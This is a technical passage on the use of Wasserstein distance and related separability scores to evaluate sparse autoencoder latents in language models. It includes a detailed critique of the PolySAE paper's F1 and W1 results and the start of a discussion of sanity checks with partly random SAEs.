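This explains why W1 rose from 0.76 to 3.82 in the first section when one review's value changed from 1.7 to 17. The largest gap stayed at 0.6, but the gap of 0.2 in the last row stretched from 1.4 to 17 and accounted for 82% of the total area.

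In *Wasserstein Fair Classification*, Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues (2019) proved that for scores between 0 and 1, W1 is the gap between two groups' shares above a cut-off, averaged equally over all cut-offs. They compared groups of people, such as men and women, rather than classes of text, and they wanted the distance to be small. If it is zero, a decision based on the score is independent of the group at every cut-off.

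Their scores were probabilities, so the scale was fixed, but a latent's values have no fixed upper limit. If they run from 0 to $R$, W1 is $R$ times the average gap. For the ten reviews, W1 is 1.7 × 0.45. A larger W1 can mean that the classes differ more at a typical cut-off, or only that $R$ is larger. Koromilas and colleagues describe W1 as capturing "global distributional separation". That is accurate for the average gap, but W1 also depends on $R$.

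### What W1 adds to the mean difference

The mean difference is also an area. It is the integral of the same gap with its sign left on:

$$\bar z^{\,+} - \bar z^{\,-} = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \bigl(G_-(t) - G_+(t)\bigr)\, dt$$

In the mean difference, stretches where the gap is negative cancel stretches where it is positive. W1 counts both as positive, so it is at least as large as the absolute mean difference, and the two are equal when the curves never cross. In the ten reviews, the averages are 1.0 and 0.24, and their difference of 0.76 equals W1.

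The inequality also follows from a more general result, Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, which Chuang, Mroueh and colleagues (2021) use in their proofs in *Measuring Generalization with Optimal Transport*. It states that W1 is the largest difference between the class averages that can be obtained by transforming the values with a function whose output never changes by more than its input does. The function that leaves the values unchanged meets this condition, so W1 can't be smaller than the plain mean difference.

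The curves do cross for some latents. Suppose a latent is 1 on every negative text, 0 on half of the positive texts and 2 on the other half. Both classes have a mean of 1, so the mean difference is 0, and the AUROC is 0.5. W1 is 1, because all the probability mass has to move a distance of 1. This difference is real, since the rule "positive unless the value is 1" would classify every text correctly. But selecting the latent with the largest mean difference would not select this one.

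Sparse probing usually selects latents by the difference between their mean activations in the two classes, and Koromilas and colleagues do this before they compute W1. A latent with a large mean difference is usually active both more often and more strongly in one class, so its cumulative distribution curves for the two classes cross little or not at all. W1 is then close to the mean difference used to select the latent.

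W1 therefore fails in the same cases as selecting latents by mean difference. In the previous section's example, the two latents have W1 values of 3 and 0.9, the same as their mean differences, so W1 also favours the worse detector. Comparing two SAEs on W1 mostly means comparing their largest mean differences. The comparison is still informative, but it can't independently confirm that the selected latent was a good choice.

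### The latent's scale

Multiplying every value of a latent by $a$ multiplies W1 by $\lvert a\rvert$. For an SAE this matters because the size of a latent's values is partly arbitrary. In the toy SAE of the first section, latent 1 had the value 2.0 on the word "Great" and the decoder direction (1, 0). With a value of 20 and a direction of (0.1, 0), it would add exactly the same vector to the reconstruction. More generally,

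$$(a z_i)\left(\tfrac{1}{a} w_i\right) = z_i w_i$$

where $w_i$ is the decoder direction and $a$ is positive. The encoder can produce the larger value if its weights and bias for that latent grow by the same factor. Anyone could raise an SAE's W1 tenfold in this way without training it further or changing a single reconstruction.

F1 is much less sensitive, because a refitted probe moves its cut-off along with the values. But if training penalizes large probe weights, a latent with very small values is still at a disadvantage, because it needs a large weight.

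Training an SAE doesn't always fix the scale of its latents. A penalty on the sum of the latent values favours small latents and long decoder directions, so designers have to fix the length of the directions. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, and multiplying all of its latents by the same number doesn't change which ones it keeps. Unless the designers fix the decoder lengths, the overall scale of its latents depends on how the SAE was initialized and how training went.

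The training algorithm of Koromilas and colleagues includes an optional step that multiplies each latent by its decoder length before choosing the largest ones, then divides by that length afterwards. This stops the scale from affecting which latents are active, but the output values are still in the original units, so the scale still affects W1.

The scale of W1 also differs between language models. In the same authors' results for identifying a document's language with a standard TopK SAE, W1 is 0.019 for GPT-2 Small and 0.0016 for the larger Pythia-1.4B, even though F1 is higher for Pythia-1.4B (0.98, compared with 0.68 for GPT-2 Small).

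### Latents that are mostly zero

Most latents are zero on most texts, so in both classes much of the sand sits at zero and doesn't move. For a latent that is either 0 or some fixed value $v$,

$$W_1 = v \cdot \lvert TPR - FPR\rvert$$

where the two rates are the shares of positive and negative texts on which it is active. The formula multiplies how strongly the latent fires by how much more often it fires in one class, and a high value of either can hide a low value of the other.

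Compare three such latents on balanced data:

| Latent | Active on positives | Active on negatives | Value when active | F1 | W1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| B | 30% | 10% | 10 | 0.43 | 2 |
| C | 2% | 0% | 5 | 0.04 | 0.1 |

Latent A is a perfect detector, but its W1 is much lower than latent B's. Latent B's F1 is below the 0.67 obtained by always answering "positive". Latent C has the same W1 as latent A, even though it misses 98% of the positive texts.

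Pooling also changes $v$. If the "refund" latent from the previous section fired once in every positive text and never in a negative one, W1 would be 12 with the maximum over tokens and 0.12 with the mean, while F1 would be 1 in both cases. W1 values are therefore comparable only between studies that use the same pooling and texts of similar length.

### Distance that arises by chance

Two samples from the same distribution almost never contain exactly the same values, so W1 between them is above zero. In a finite dataset, for example, a useless latent that has the value 10 on 20% of texts, whatever their class, will be active slightly more often in one class than in the other.

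| Texts per class | Average W1 of the useless latent |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.64 |
| 500 | 0.20 |
| 5,000 | 0.06 |

Latent A, the perfect detector, has a W1 of 0.1, so the useless latent has a higher W1 on average even with 500 texts per class. Halving the distance that arises by chance requires four times as many texts.

Searching through many latents makes this worse. Among 16,384 such latents, the highest W1 would be about 1.0 by chance on the 500 texts per class used to choose the latent. On new texts, that latent's W1 would drop to 0.20 rather than zero. Held-out data therefore fully corrects AUROC but not W1, because a distance can't be negative, so chance differences never cancel out.

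Researchers can measure the chance distance by shuffling the labels. They keep the latent's values, assign the labels at random in the same proportions, and compute W1 again, usually a thousand times or more. For the ten reviews, they can go through all 252 ways of splitting the values into two groups of five. The average W1 across these splits is 0.40, more than half of the 0.76 that the real labels give. 24 of the splits reach 0.76 or more, so a distance at least this large would occur by chance almost 10% of the time. If researchers used the same texts to select the latent, they also have to repeat the selection after each shuffle.

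There is no standard table of chance values to use instead. Ramdas and colleagues show that the chance distribution of W1 depends on how the values are distributed, so it differs from latent to latent, whereas the chance distribution of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the same for all continuous distributions. They suggest that the extra computing is one reason people sometimes overlook tests based on distances like W1.

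W1 can also compare points in many dimensions, such as the values of several latents together, but chance distances then shrink far more slowly as texts are added. According to Ramdas and colleagues, the error in three or more dimensions falls in proportion to $n^{-1/d}$, where $n$ is the number of texts and $d$ the number of dimensions. Halving the error takes 32 times as many texts with five latents and 65,536 times as many with sixteen. Sorting also no longer gives the distance, and exact methods take time that grows at least as fast as $n^3$. Computing W1 for each latent and averaging the results is therefore a better way to score a whole SAE.

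### Repairs and what they cost

The simplest way to fix the scale problem is to multiply each latent's value by the length of its decoder direction. The product measures how far the latent moves the reconstruction, which stays the same if the latent grows and its direction shrinks by the same factor. The corrected W1 is in the units of the model's activations, so it still can't be compared across models or layers with activations of different sizes. A strong but unreliable latent can also score higher than a weak but perfect one. For example, B would score higher than A if both had decoder directions of length 1.

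A second option is to divide W1 by the standard deviation of the latent over all the texts from both classes, which removes the units. On balanced data, latent A now scores 2 and latent B scores 0.5, which is the right order. But the standard deviation, and therefore the score, depends on the mix of classes. If only 5% of the texts are positive, latent A scores 4.6 instead of 2. Averaging the spread within each class would avoid this, but latent A doesn't vary within either class, so its score would require dividing by zero.

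Outliers also distort the standardised score. Changing the highest of the ten values from 1.7 to 17 raises plain W1 but lowers the standardised score from 1.24 to 0.77, because the standard deviation grows faster than the distance. Neither change reflects how well the latent separates the reviews.

Chuang and colleagues use a different measure of spread, "k-variance", which is the expected W1 between two random samples of $k$ texts or images from the same class, and so is the chance distance itself. To study why some image classifiers do better than others on new images, they divided each classifier's margin, the lead of the correct class over the next most likely class, by k-variance. In one group of networks trained on the CIFAR images, a score for how well the margin predicts the drop in performance on new images rose from 0.39 to 40.92. Dividing by the ordinary variance of the features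 instead gave 38.18. This suggests that the distance between classes is more informative relative to the spread within them, though the evidence comes from image classifiers, not SAEs. For a single latent, k-variance shrinks as $k$ grows, so dividing W1 by it gives a ratio that depends on sample size and is closer to a test of whether any difference exists than to a measure of how large it is.

The most thorough repair is to replace each value by its rank among all texts, divided by the number of texts, with tied values sharing their average rank. Scale and outliers then have no effect. For balanced classes the result is easy to work out. Half of all texts are positive, and on average half of those lie below a given positive text. The other half are negative, and on average a share equal to the AUROC lies below it. The average rank is therefore

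$$\tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{2}AUROC \quad \text{for positive texts,} \qquad \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - AUROC) \quad \text{for negative texts.}$$

The difference between the two classes' mean normalized ranks is $AUROC - \tfrac{1}{2}$. If their cumulative distribution curves don't cross, W1 equals the absolute difference in means, so W1 on these ranks is $\lvert AUROC - \tfrac{1}{2}\rvert$. The ten reviews have an AUROC of 0.82 and a W1 on ranks of 0.32.

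| Score | Latent A | Latent B | Ten reviews | Ten reviews, 1.7 changed to 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain W1 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.76 | 3.82 |
| W1 / standard deviation | 2 | 0.5 | 1.24 | 0.77 |
| W1 on ranks | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Best balanced accuracy | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

W1 computed on ranks puts the latents in the same order as balanced accuracy and isn't distorted by the outlier. But it adds nothing to a paper that reports AUROC, because W1 on ranks can be calculated from AUROC for every latent whose curves don't cross.

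Ramdas and colleagues construct a related version that replaces each value in one sample with the share of the other sample below it. Its chance distribution is always the same, so shuffling is unnecessary. But their proof assumes continuous distributions, and a latent that is exactly zero on most texts doesn't have one, so shuffling the labels is still safer for SAEs.

### Jensen–Shannon separability

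Another approach is to measure how little the two distributions overlap and ignore how far apart they are. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, do this with the Jensen–Shannon distance. For $k$ concepts, let $f_1, \dots, f_k$ be the distributions of a unit's values on texts of each concept, and let $M$ be their average. With $H$ for entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, the score is

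$$D_{JS} = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i} H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}$$

The measure is 0 if all the distributions are identical and 1 if none of them overlap. It is averaged over every unit in a layer.

Rescaling a latent doesn't change this score, provided the method used to estimate the distributions rescales with it. Latent A gets the maximum of 1 and latent B gets 0.22. But once two distributions stop overlapping, the score stays at 1, whether they are 0.1 or 100 apart.

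The best score that any rule can reach, including rules with several cut-offs, also depends on overlap alone. The relevant measure is the total variation distance, which *A Central Limit Theorem for $L_p$ transportation cost with applications to Fairness* (2018) describes as "of very different nature" from the Wasserstein distance. The two can still agree in practice. In that paper's simulations, which used the output of a logistic regression, a smaller Wasserstein distance between two groups made it harder to tell from the output which group a case belonged to. All of those outputs came from one kind of model, so the simulations didn't involve comparing latents with different units.

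Fereidouni and colleagues compared Gemma-2-2B's own activations with four SAEs trained on them:

| Units | Active per token | Part of speech | News topic | Emotion | Encyclopedia category | Named entity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own activations | all | 0.343 | 0.366 | 0.322 | 0.405 | 0.308 |
| SAE, 16,000 latents | 285 | 0.425 | 0.567 | 0.389 | 0.543 | 0.511 |
| SAE, 16,000 latents | 116 | 0.539 | 0.650 | 0.431 | 0.621 | 0.581 |
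| SAE, 65,000 latents | 197 | 0.549 | 0.626 | 0.407 | 0.644 | 0.537 |
| SAE, 65,000 latents | 93 | 0.600 | 0.709 | 0.446 | 0.680 | 0.621 |

Every SAE scored higher than the model's own activations on all five tasks, and at each width the SAE with fewer active latents scored higher. The authors found the same advantage for an SAE on an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They conclude that SAEs separate concepts better and that sparsity plays a critical role.

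Part of the pattern may come from the definition of the score. A unit whose activations all belong to one concept automatically scores 1. With four equally common news topics, a latent that fires on just two random texts has a one in four chance of scoring 1. Wide, sparse SAEs tend to have more latents that rarely fire, and the average includes all of them. In another part of the study, the authors excluded latents that fired on fewer than 10% of a concept's texts. Repeating the comparison with shuffled labels would show how much of the difference is due to rarity.

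The score also depends on how finely one divides the range of values. If every distinct value among the ten reviews gets its own bin, the Jensen–Shannon distance is 0.82, because 0.8 and 0.9 count as completely different. With two bins, above and below 0.5, it is 0.53. Fereidouni and colleagues use 2,048 bins and some smoothing to estimate the distributions in their concept-removal experiments, and they acknowledge that the number of bins affects the accuracy of these estimates.

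Those experiments are the best evidence that the score measures something useful. Each one reduced the values of the units associated with one concept to try to stop the model from recognising it. Success was the drop in accuracy on that concept minus the average drop on the others. Across tasks, models and SAEs, success correlated with the separability score at r = 0.771 for methods that reduce some values more than others, and at r = 0.657 for setting the units to zero.

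The correlation pools SAEs with the models' own activations, which had low separability and were usually harder to edit precisely, so it could partly reflect other differences between SAEs and activations. On the emotion task with DeepSeek-R1, the SAE had a separability of 0.643, compared with 0.291 for the model's own activations, but the paper's own removal method did slightly worse on the SAE, with a success score of 0.092 compared with 0.100.

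### Transport between features

Some researchers use Wasserstein distances to compare features with each other instead of comparing two classes of text. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) looks for latents with the same meaning in different layers of a model. It represents each latent by the model's activations on the tokens where the latent is most active, weighted by how strongly the latent fires on each token. The distance between two latents is the Wasserstein distance between their weighted sets of activations.

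The weights always add up to 1, so this distance doesn't depend on the scale of a latent's activations. A latent with the values 4, 3 and 1 on its top three tokens has weights of 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125, and so does a latent with the values 40, 30 and 10. The method compares activations in hundreds of dimensions or more, where sampling error shrinks slowly as the sample grows. Cao and colleagues prove that it still finds the right match if the best candidate leads the runner-up by more than twice the estimation error, but real latents may not meet that condition.

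The same idea extends to two classes if we divide W1 by the latent's average value over a balanced set of texts. The result doesn't depend on the latent's scale and can't exceed 2 for a latent that is never negative. Latent A scores 2 and latent B scores 1, but latent C also scores 2 even though it misses nearly all the positive texts. Dividing by the average value therefore turns W1 into a measure of selectivity, which would need to be paired with a separate measure of completeness.

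*Wasserstein Distances, Neuronal Entanglement, and Sparsity* (Sawmya, Kong and colleagues, 2025) identifies "Wasserstein neurons" by the distance between a neuron's outputs and a Gaussian distribution, which is unrelated to class separation. A large distance is a sign that the neuron is highly entangled, which is nearly the opposite of what a large W1 between two classes is supposed to indicate.

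## A worked case: the PolySAE results

PolySAE is a good test case because Koromilas and colleagues report both probing F1 and W1 for the same SAEs and tasks, with enough individual scores for readers to check whether the two measures agree.

### A decoder that multiplies latents

If a "star" latent and a "coffee" latent are active together, a standard SAE's decoder can only add their two directions. Koromilas and colleagues argue that this can't capture a word such as "Starbucks", whose meaning is not a star plus a coffee, so a standard SAE needs a separate latent for it. PolySAE's decoder can also use products of latents:

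$$\hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + y_1 + \lambda_2\, y_2 + \lambda_3\, y_3$$

$y_1$ is the usual sum, $y_2$ depends on pairs of latents, and $y_3$ depends on triples. Training sets the weights $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$. If both were zero, PolySAE would be an ordinary SAE.

With 16,384 latents there are 134 million pairs, far too many to give each its own direction. PolySAE therefore uses a matrix $U$ to compress the latents into a shorter list of numbers, $s = zU$, and builds all three terms from that list:

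$$y_1 = C_1 s, \qquad y_2 = C_2 s^2, \qquad y_3 = C_3 s^3$$

The powers apply to each entry of $s$ separately, and the last two terms use only the first 64 or 128 entries. Squaring is what creates the products. If two latents with values $z_1$ and $z_2$ enter one entry of $s$ with weights $u_1$ and $u_2$, its square is

$$(u_1 z_1 + u_2 z_2)^2 = u_1^2 z_1^2 + u_2^2 z_2^2 + 2u_1u_2\, z_1 z_2 .$$

The last term is zero unless both latents are active, so it can add something that neither latent adds alone. For GPT-2 Small, the extra terms make the SAE about 3% larger.

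The encoder keeps its usual form, but it trains together with the new decoder, so it learns different weights. The new decoder can affect F1 and W1 only through these weights, because both scores are calculated from the latents, not the reconstruction.

### The comparison and the claims

The comparison covers four language models: GPT-2 Small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-2B. For each model, the authors trained a standard SAE and a PolySAE with each of three sparsity methods: TopK, BatchTopK (which keeps the largest values across a batch of tokens, so the number per token can vary) and Matryoshka. Every SAE has 16,384 latents and a sparsity setting of 64 active latents per token.

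The six sets of tasks come from SAEBench's probing datasets, with Amazon review sentiment and category counted separately. Each probe uses one latent, selected by mean difference. Four models, three sparsifiers and six sets of tasks give 72 comparisons between a standard SAE and a PolySAE.

Koromilas and colleagues claim that PolySAE improves F1 by about 8% on average, with similar reconstruction error, and gives Wasserstein distances (W1) 2 to 10 times larger. They added W1 to check that the F1 gains don't come only from well-placed cut-offs.

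The averages, counts and ratios below are new calculations from the published scores and don't appear in the paper.

### Where the F1 gains come from

Across all 72 comparisons, PolySAE raises average F1 from 66.4 to 74.7 on a scale of 0 to 100. The "8%" is a gain of about 8 points, or a relative increase of 12%. PolySAE has the higher F1 in 65 of the 72 comparisons, so the improvement isn't limited to a few of them.

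The gain varies a lot between models, though. It averages 11.7 points on GPT-2 Small, 9.5 on Pythia-410M, 8.5 on Pythia-1.4B and 3.3 on Gemma-2-2B, the largest of the four models. It also varies between tasks, averaging 15.7 points for identifying a document's language and between 4.8 and 8.1 for the other five sets of tasks.

On Gemma-2-2B, language identification accounts for more than 80% of the total gain in F1. Across the model's other 15 comparisons, F1 rises by only 0.7 points on average, and it falls in four of them. The results table has no error bars, so readers can't tell whether 0.7 points is more than the normal variation between training runs.

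Many of the scores are also low. If the classes are balanced, a classifier that always predicts positive gets an F1 of 66.7. Of the 72 standard SAE scores, 45 are below that, compared with 17 of the 72 PolySAE scores. On Gemma-2-2B, 12 of the 18 scores are below it for each method.

Differences between scores this low are hard to interpret. On Amazon sentiment, for example, the Matryoshka version of PolySAE raises F1 on Gemma-2-2B from 57.3 to 61.7. On balanced data, a probe that guessed at random could raise its F1 by the same amount by answering "positive" 81% of the time instead of 67%.

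This comparison depends on the base rates, which the paper doesn't state. If only 20% of the texts were positive, every SAE in the table would easily beat the always-positive score. The paper also doesn't say whether its F1 is for the positive class or a macro average.

There is some doubt about whether the scores are F1 or accuracy. Koromilas and colleagues label them F1 but once call the gains "probing accuracy". SAEBench's original probing measure is accuracy, and *Feature Hedging* (2025), which also uses SAEBench's single-latent probes, describes its results as accuracy. If the PolySAE paper's scores were accuracies on balanced tasks, the baseline would be 50 and all 144 scores would be above it. The PolySAE scores would still be higher on average, but the weakest latents would look better than they do when the scores are read as F1.

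### W1 rises even when F1 falls

W1 is higher for PolySAE in all 72 comparisons, including the seven in which F1 is lower. The largest disagreement is for Amazon sentiment with BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B, where F1 falls from 71.1 to 56.4 while W1 rises from 0.0028 to 0.0102, a factor of 3.6.

The two results are compatible, since a strong but unreliable latent can have a large W1 and a poor F1. But the PolySAE paper uses W1 to confirm that the F1 gains are genuine, which W1 can't do because it rises whether F1 goes up or down.

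One possible explanation is that PolySAE's latents have larger values. If they all grew by the same factor, W1 would grow by that factor on every task, regardless of how F1 changed. The TopK results nearly fit this pattern. Each cell below gives the change in F1, in points, then the factor by which W1 grows.

| Task | GPT-2 Small | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1.4B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | +18.4, ×1.9 | +0.6, ×3.4 | −1.0, ×4.9 | +8.2, ×2.3 |
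| Profession | +14.5, ×2.2 | +3.4, ×3.5 | +4.7, ×4.6 | −4.9, ×2.4 |
| Amazon sentiment | +7.1, ×2.3 | +14.4, ×3.3 | +18.6, ×4.6 | −7.3, ×2.4 |
| Programming language | +9.6, ×2.4 | +9.4, ×3.5 | +5.4, ×4.8 | +3.4, ×2.6 |
| News topic | +9.6, ×2.2 | +1.5, ×3.3 | +6.1, ×4.5 | +1.2, ×2.3 |
| Amazon category | +5.7, ×2.4 | +5.6, ×3.5 | +2.1, ×4.8 | +3.7, ×2.3 |

On Pythia-1.4B, F1 rises by 18.6 points for sentiment and falls by 1.0 for language identification, but W1 grows by almost the same factor in both cases. If better separation caused the growth in W1, W1 should have grown more for sentiment. On GPT-2 Small, language identification has the largest F1 gain and the smallest increase in W1.

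In the language result on Pythia-1.4B, the standard SAE's latent already has an F1 of 97.8, so it classifies nearly every text correctly and has little room to improve. If W1 describes that same latent, a fivefold increase in W1 must come almost entirely from larger values. A latent's average over a text can grow because the latent fires more strongly or because it fires on more of the tokens. Firing on more tokens would be a real change in what the latent detects, but to explain the table, it would have to happen to nearly the same degree on all six sets of tasks. That seems less likely than a change of scale.

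### Where the scale explanation fits less well

With BatchTopK, W1 doesn't grow by the same factor on every task. On Gemma-2-2B, it grows about 7-fold for language, profession and news topic, but only about 3.5-fold for the other three sets of tasks. F1 rises by 13.1 points on average in the first group and falls by 3.9 in the second. Both Pythia models show a similar but less regular split in their W1 factors. Some of the increase in W1 with BatchTopK may therefore reflect better separation.

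Individual latents can also differ in scale, so uneven factors don't rule out a scale effect. Some of the factors are imprecise because the paper reports W1 in thousandths, rounded to one decimal place. For news topics on Pythia-410M, W1 rises from 0.3 to 4.4 thousandths with BatchTopK, so the true factor could be anywhere from 12 to 18. Rounding also affects how regular the TopK results appear. The factor of 3.5 for Amazon categories on Pythia-410M could be as low as 3.0 or as high as 4.1.

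The near-constant TopK factors suggest a scale effect but don't prove one. PolySAE could improve separation by a similar factor on every task, though that would be a strange coincidence given how much the changes in F1 vary.

### What could make the values larger

Nothing in the PolySAE decoder fixes the overall scale of its latents. Any positive number $a$ gives the same reconstruction after these changes:

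$$z \to a z, \qquad C_1 \to \frac{C_1}{a}, \qquad C_2 \to \frac{C_2}{a^2}, \qquad C_3 \to \frac{C_3}{a^3}$$

Training keeps the columns of $U$ orthonormal, which fixes the size of $U$, but the three output matrices can still compensate for any change in the size of the latents. A standard SAE has a single decoder matrix, so there is no particular reason for the two designs to learn latents of the same size.

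In practice, SAEs trade latent size against decoder length. OpenMOSS's SAE library has an option to prevent this, but the option targets a trade caused by a sparsity penalty, which TopK SAEs don't have.

The decoder lengths would show whether the scale changed, but Koromilas and colleagues don't report them or say whether the SAEs in the main comparison used the algorithm's optional step for ranking latents by these lengths. In the February 2026 preprint, the algorithm multiplies each latent by its decoder length and doesn't divide by it afterwards. The published latents could therefore have different scales depending on which version of the algorithm produced them.

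### Which latents does W1 cover?

The results table lists both F1 and W1 under single-latent probing, which suggests that both describe the selected latent. But the text defines W1 only as the distance between "class-conditional activation distributions", and that distance could also be averaged over many latents.

The size of the numbers makes the second reading plausible. For language identification on Pythia-1.4B, the standard TopK SAE has a W1 of 0.0016. If this were the value for a single latent with a decoder direction of length 1, the latent would shift the average reconstruction by only about 0.0016 between the two classes. The SAE's mean squared error is 0.23, so its typical error is at least 0.48, or 300 times as large. A latent that small would barely affect the reconstruction, so training would be unlikely to produce it. An average of 0.0016 over all 16,384 latents would add up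 to about 26, which is more plausible. Very long decoder directions could also explain the small value.

If W1 is an average over all latents, it can't show whether the selected latent's F1 gain came from a well-placed cut-off, because it mostly describes other latents. Most of those are unrelated to the task, so part of their distance would come from chance. Chance distances also grow with the scale of the latents, so a common change of scale would again multiply W1 by nearly the same factor on every task.

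### Five latents instead of one

On SAEBench's probing tasks, Karvonen and colleagues found that the advantage of SAEs over principal component analysis, which identifies the main directions of variation in data, grows substantially from k = 1 to k = 5. They suggest that SAEs may be especially good at capturing concepts that need several latents. A comparison at k = 1 alone could therefore understate how well an SAE represents a concept.

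Koromilas and colleagues report how much F1 rises between k = 1 and k = 5. Adding these increases to the single-latent scores gives PolySAE's lead at k = 5, averaged across the three sparsifiers.

| Language model | PolySAE's lead at k = 1 | PolySAE's lead at k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 11.7 | 4.1 |
| Pythia-410M | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 8.5 | 8.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.3 | 0.3 |

PolySAE still leads by about 9 points on the two Pythia models. Its lead shrinks by almost two thirds on GPT-2 Small and nearly disappears on Gemma-2-2B. With TopK alone, its lead on GPT-2 Small falls from 10.8 points to 2.4.

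The authors suggest that PolySAE concentrates a concept in fewer latents, so adding more latents helps less. This fits the GPT-2 Small results, where PolySAE's best latent is much better than the standard SAE's, but the standard SAE catches up with four more latents. Such concentration would be an advantage for anyone who wants to use a single latent as a detector.

Greater concentration doesn't explain the TopK results on Gemma-2-2B. With one latent, PolySAE scores 68.4 and the standard SAE 67.7. With five, the standard SAE leads by 84.6 to 77.6. PolySAE's lead with one latent is too small to explain why its next four add so much less. In this case, the standard SAE makes more information about the concepts available to a small probe.

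### Steering and other evidence

In a separate test, Koromilas and colleagues varied the number of active latents from 4 to 128 and the size of the SAE from about 2,000 to 16,000 latents. PolySAE had a higher mean F1 at every level of sparsity, so its advantage isn't limited to the setting used in the main comparison.

The PolySAE paper also tests whether the decoder directions can change what GPT-2 Small writes. For each of 27 concepts that combine two simpler ones, the experiment added the directions of two latents to the model's activations while it continued a prompt. With 12 prompts per concept, this gave 324 prompt–concept pairs for each condition. The paper reports that PolySAE improved mean rank by 41.5 over the standard SAE.

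In one example, the latents stand for "surgery" and "trans", and the target is "gender". Without steering, GPT-2 Small continued the prompt with a procedure called "body alignment". Steering with the standard SAE's directions left that phrase unchanged, but with PolySAE's directions the model wrote "gender identity surgery".

This is evidence of the causal kind of quality, and a change of scale can't easily explain it. For the same reconstruction, larger latent values go with shorter decoder directions, which would affect the model less. However, the paper doesn't state how strongly the directions were applied, so readers can't check whether the strength was equal for both SAEs.

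The choice of concepts may have favoured PolySAE, because all nine examples in the authors' main selection use pairs of latents that also appear in their lists of interactions learned by PolySAE. Some of the examples are less clear than the one about surgery. For "Canada" and "oil", where the target was the Keystone pipeline, the standard SAE led the model to write about the Trans Mountain pipeline, which also carries Canadian oil. In another example, which the authors list as a meaningful change, PolySAE's directions for "dragon" and "steel" were supposed to produce "iron" but produced an enemy called the "Grim Reaper".

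The authors steered only with the ordinary, first-order directions, so the results suggest that training with the new decoder improves those directions. The test provides little evidence about the products of latents, which are the main novelty of the design.

Koromilas and colleagues also report that PolySAE's decoder directions align with mean-difference directions, which run from the average activation on texts without a concept to the average on texts with it. Alignment depends on the angle between two directions, not their lengths, so a change of scale couldn't produce it. This alignment is better evidence than W1 that the latents match the concepts, although it still relies on labelled texts.

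For the products themselves, the authors compared the strength of each interaction with how often its two latents are active together. The correlation was only 0.06, compared with 0.82 for the covariance between latents in a standard SAE. They conclude that the interactions capture more than frequent word pairs. Some of this contrast is to be expected, because covariance is calculated from joint activity, while interaction strength is calculated from decoder weights. They also had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rate about 70,000 interactions for how well the texts matched the combined concept, and 12% scored above 0.9 out of 1. Some interactions therefore seem to have a recognisable meaning, but this doesn't show that the individual latents separate the classes better.

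### Measurements that would settle the scale question

The simplest check, which needs no labels, would be to run both SAEs on the same ordinary text and compare the average size of their latents. If scale explains the TopK results, PolySAE's average should be larger by roughly the factors in the table above: 2.2 on GPT-2 Small, 3.4 on Pythia-410M, 4.7 on Pythia-1.4B and 2.4 on Gemma-2-2B. If the averages were about the same, the scale explanation would be wrong.

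A second test would be to recompute W1 with shuffled labels. If that distance also grew by a factor of 4.7 on Pythia-1.4B, the distance with the real labels would be no larger relative to chance than before.

AUROC for the selected latents would show directly whether the classes overlap less. It would be especially useful for Amazon sentiment with BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B, where PolySAE has a larger W1 but a lower F1. If AUROC rose there, the drop in F1 would probably be due to a poor cut-off. If it fell, PolySAE's selected latent would be worse at detecting sentiment.

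Correcting W1 itself takes more care with PolySAE than with a standard SAE. Multiplying a latent by the length of its ordinary decoder direction would leave out the products, whose effect depends on which other latents are active. A better correction would set the selected latent to zero on each text, measure how far the reconstruction moves, and compute W1 on those movements instead of the latent's raw values. The PolySAE code is public, so anyone who retrains the SAEs could make all of these measurements.

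## Comparing the score with random features and with the raw activations

The PolySAE results show which of two trained SAEs scores higher, but most of both scores may come from something other than the features the SAEs learned. Suppose a latent predicts sentiment with an accuracy of 0.72. If a random direction in the same model reaches 0.55 and a probe on the whole activation reaches 0.74, the SAE has isolated nearly everything a probe could use. If the latent still scores 0.72 but the random direction reaches 0.70 and the probe on the whole activation reaches 0.95, training has added almost nothing.

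### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs in which some parts stayed at or near their random starting values. In the Frozen Decoder version, the decoder directions stay fixed and training changes only the encoder. In the Soft-Frozen Decoder version, the decoder directions can change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction (1 means parallel, 0 means perpendicular). In the Frozen Encoder version, the weights that determine which texts activate a latent stay random, and training sets only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

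The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and SAEs with 73,728 latents, 32 times the activation's dimension. The authors repeated them on layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and on layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, where the SAEs had 131,072 latents. They varied the number of active latents per token from 80 to 320. For probing, they used SAEBench's original tasks and reported accuracy instead of F1.

The table gives their results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 with 160 active latents per token, as the mean and standard deviation over three training runs with different random seeds.

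| Measure | Fully trained | Frozen Decoder | Soft-Frozen Decoder | Frozen Encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, one latent | 0.721 ± 0.026 | 0.692 ± 0.014 | 0.659 ± 0.035 | 0.638 ± 0.013 |
| Probing, five latents | 0.849 ± 0.025 | 0.797 ± 0.014 | 0.723 ± 0.031 | 0.731 ± 0.013 |
| Explained variance | 0.852 ± 0.001 | 0.570 ± 0.004 | 0.785 ± 0.001 | 0.475 ± 0.004 |
| Causal editing (RAVEL) | 0.720 ± 0.049 | 0.554 ± 0.028 | 0.728 ± 0.038 | 0.641 ± 0.027 |

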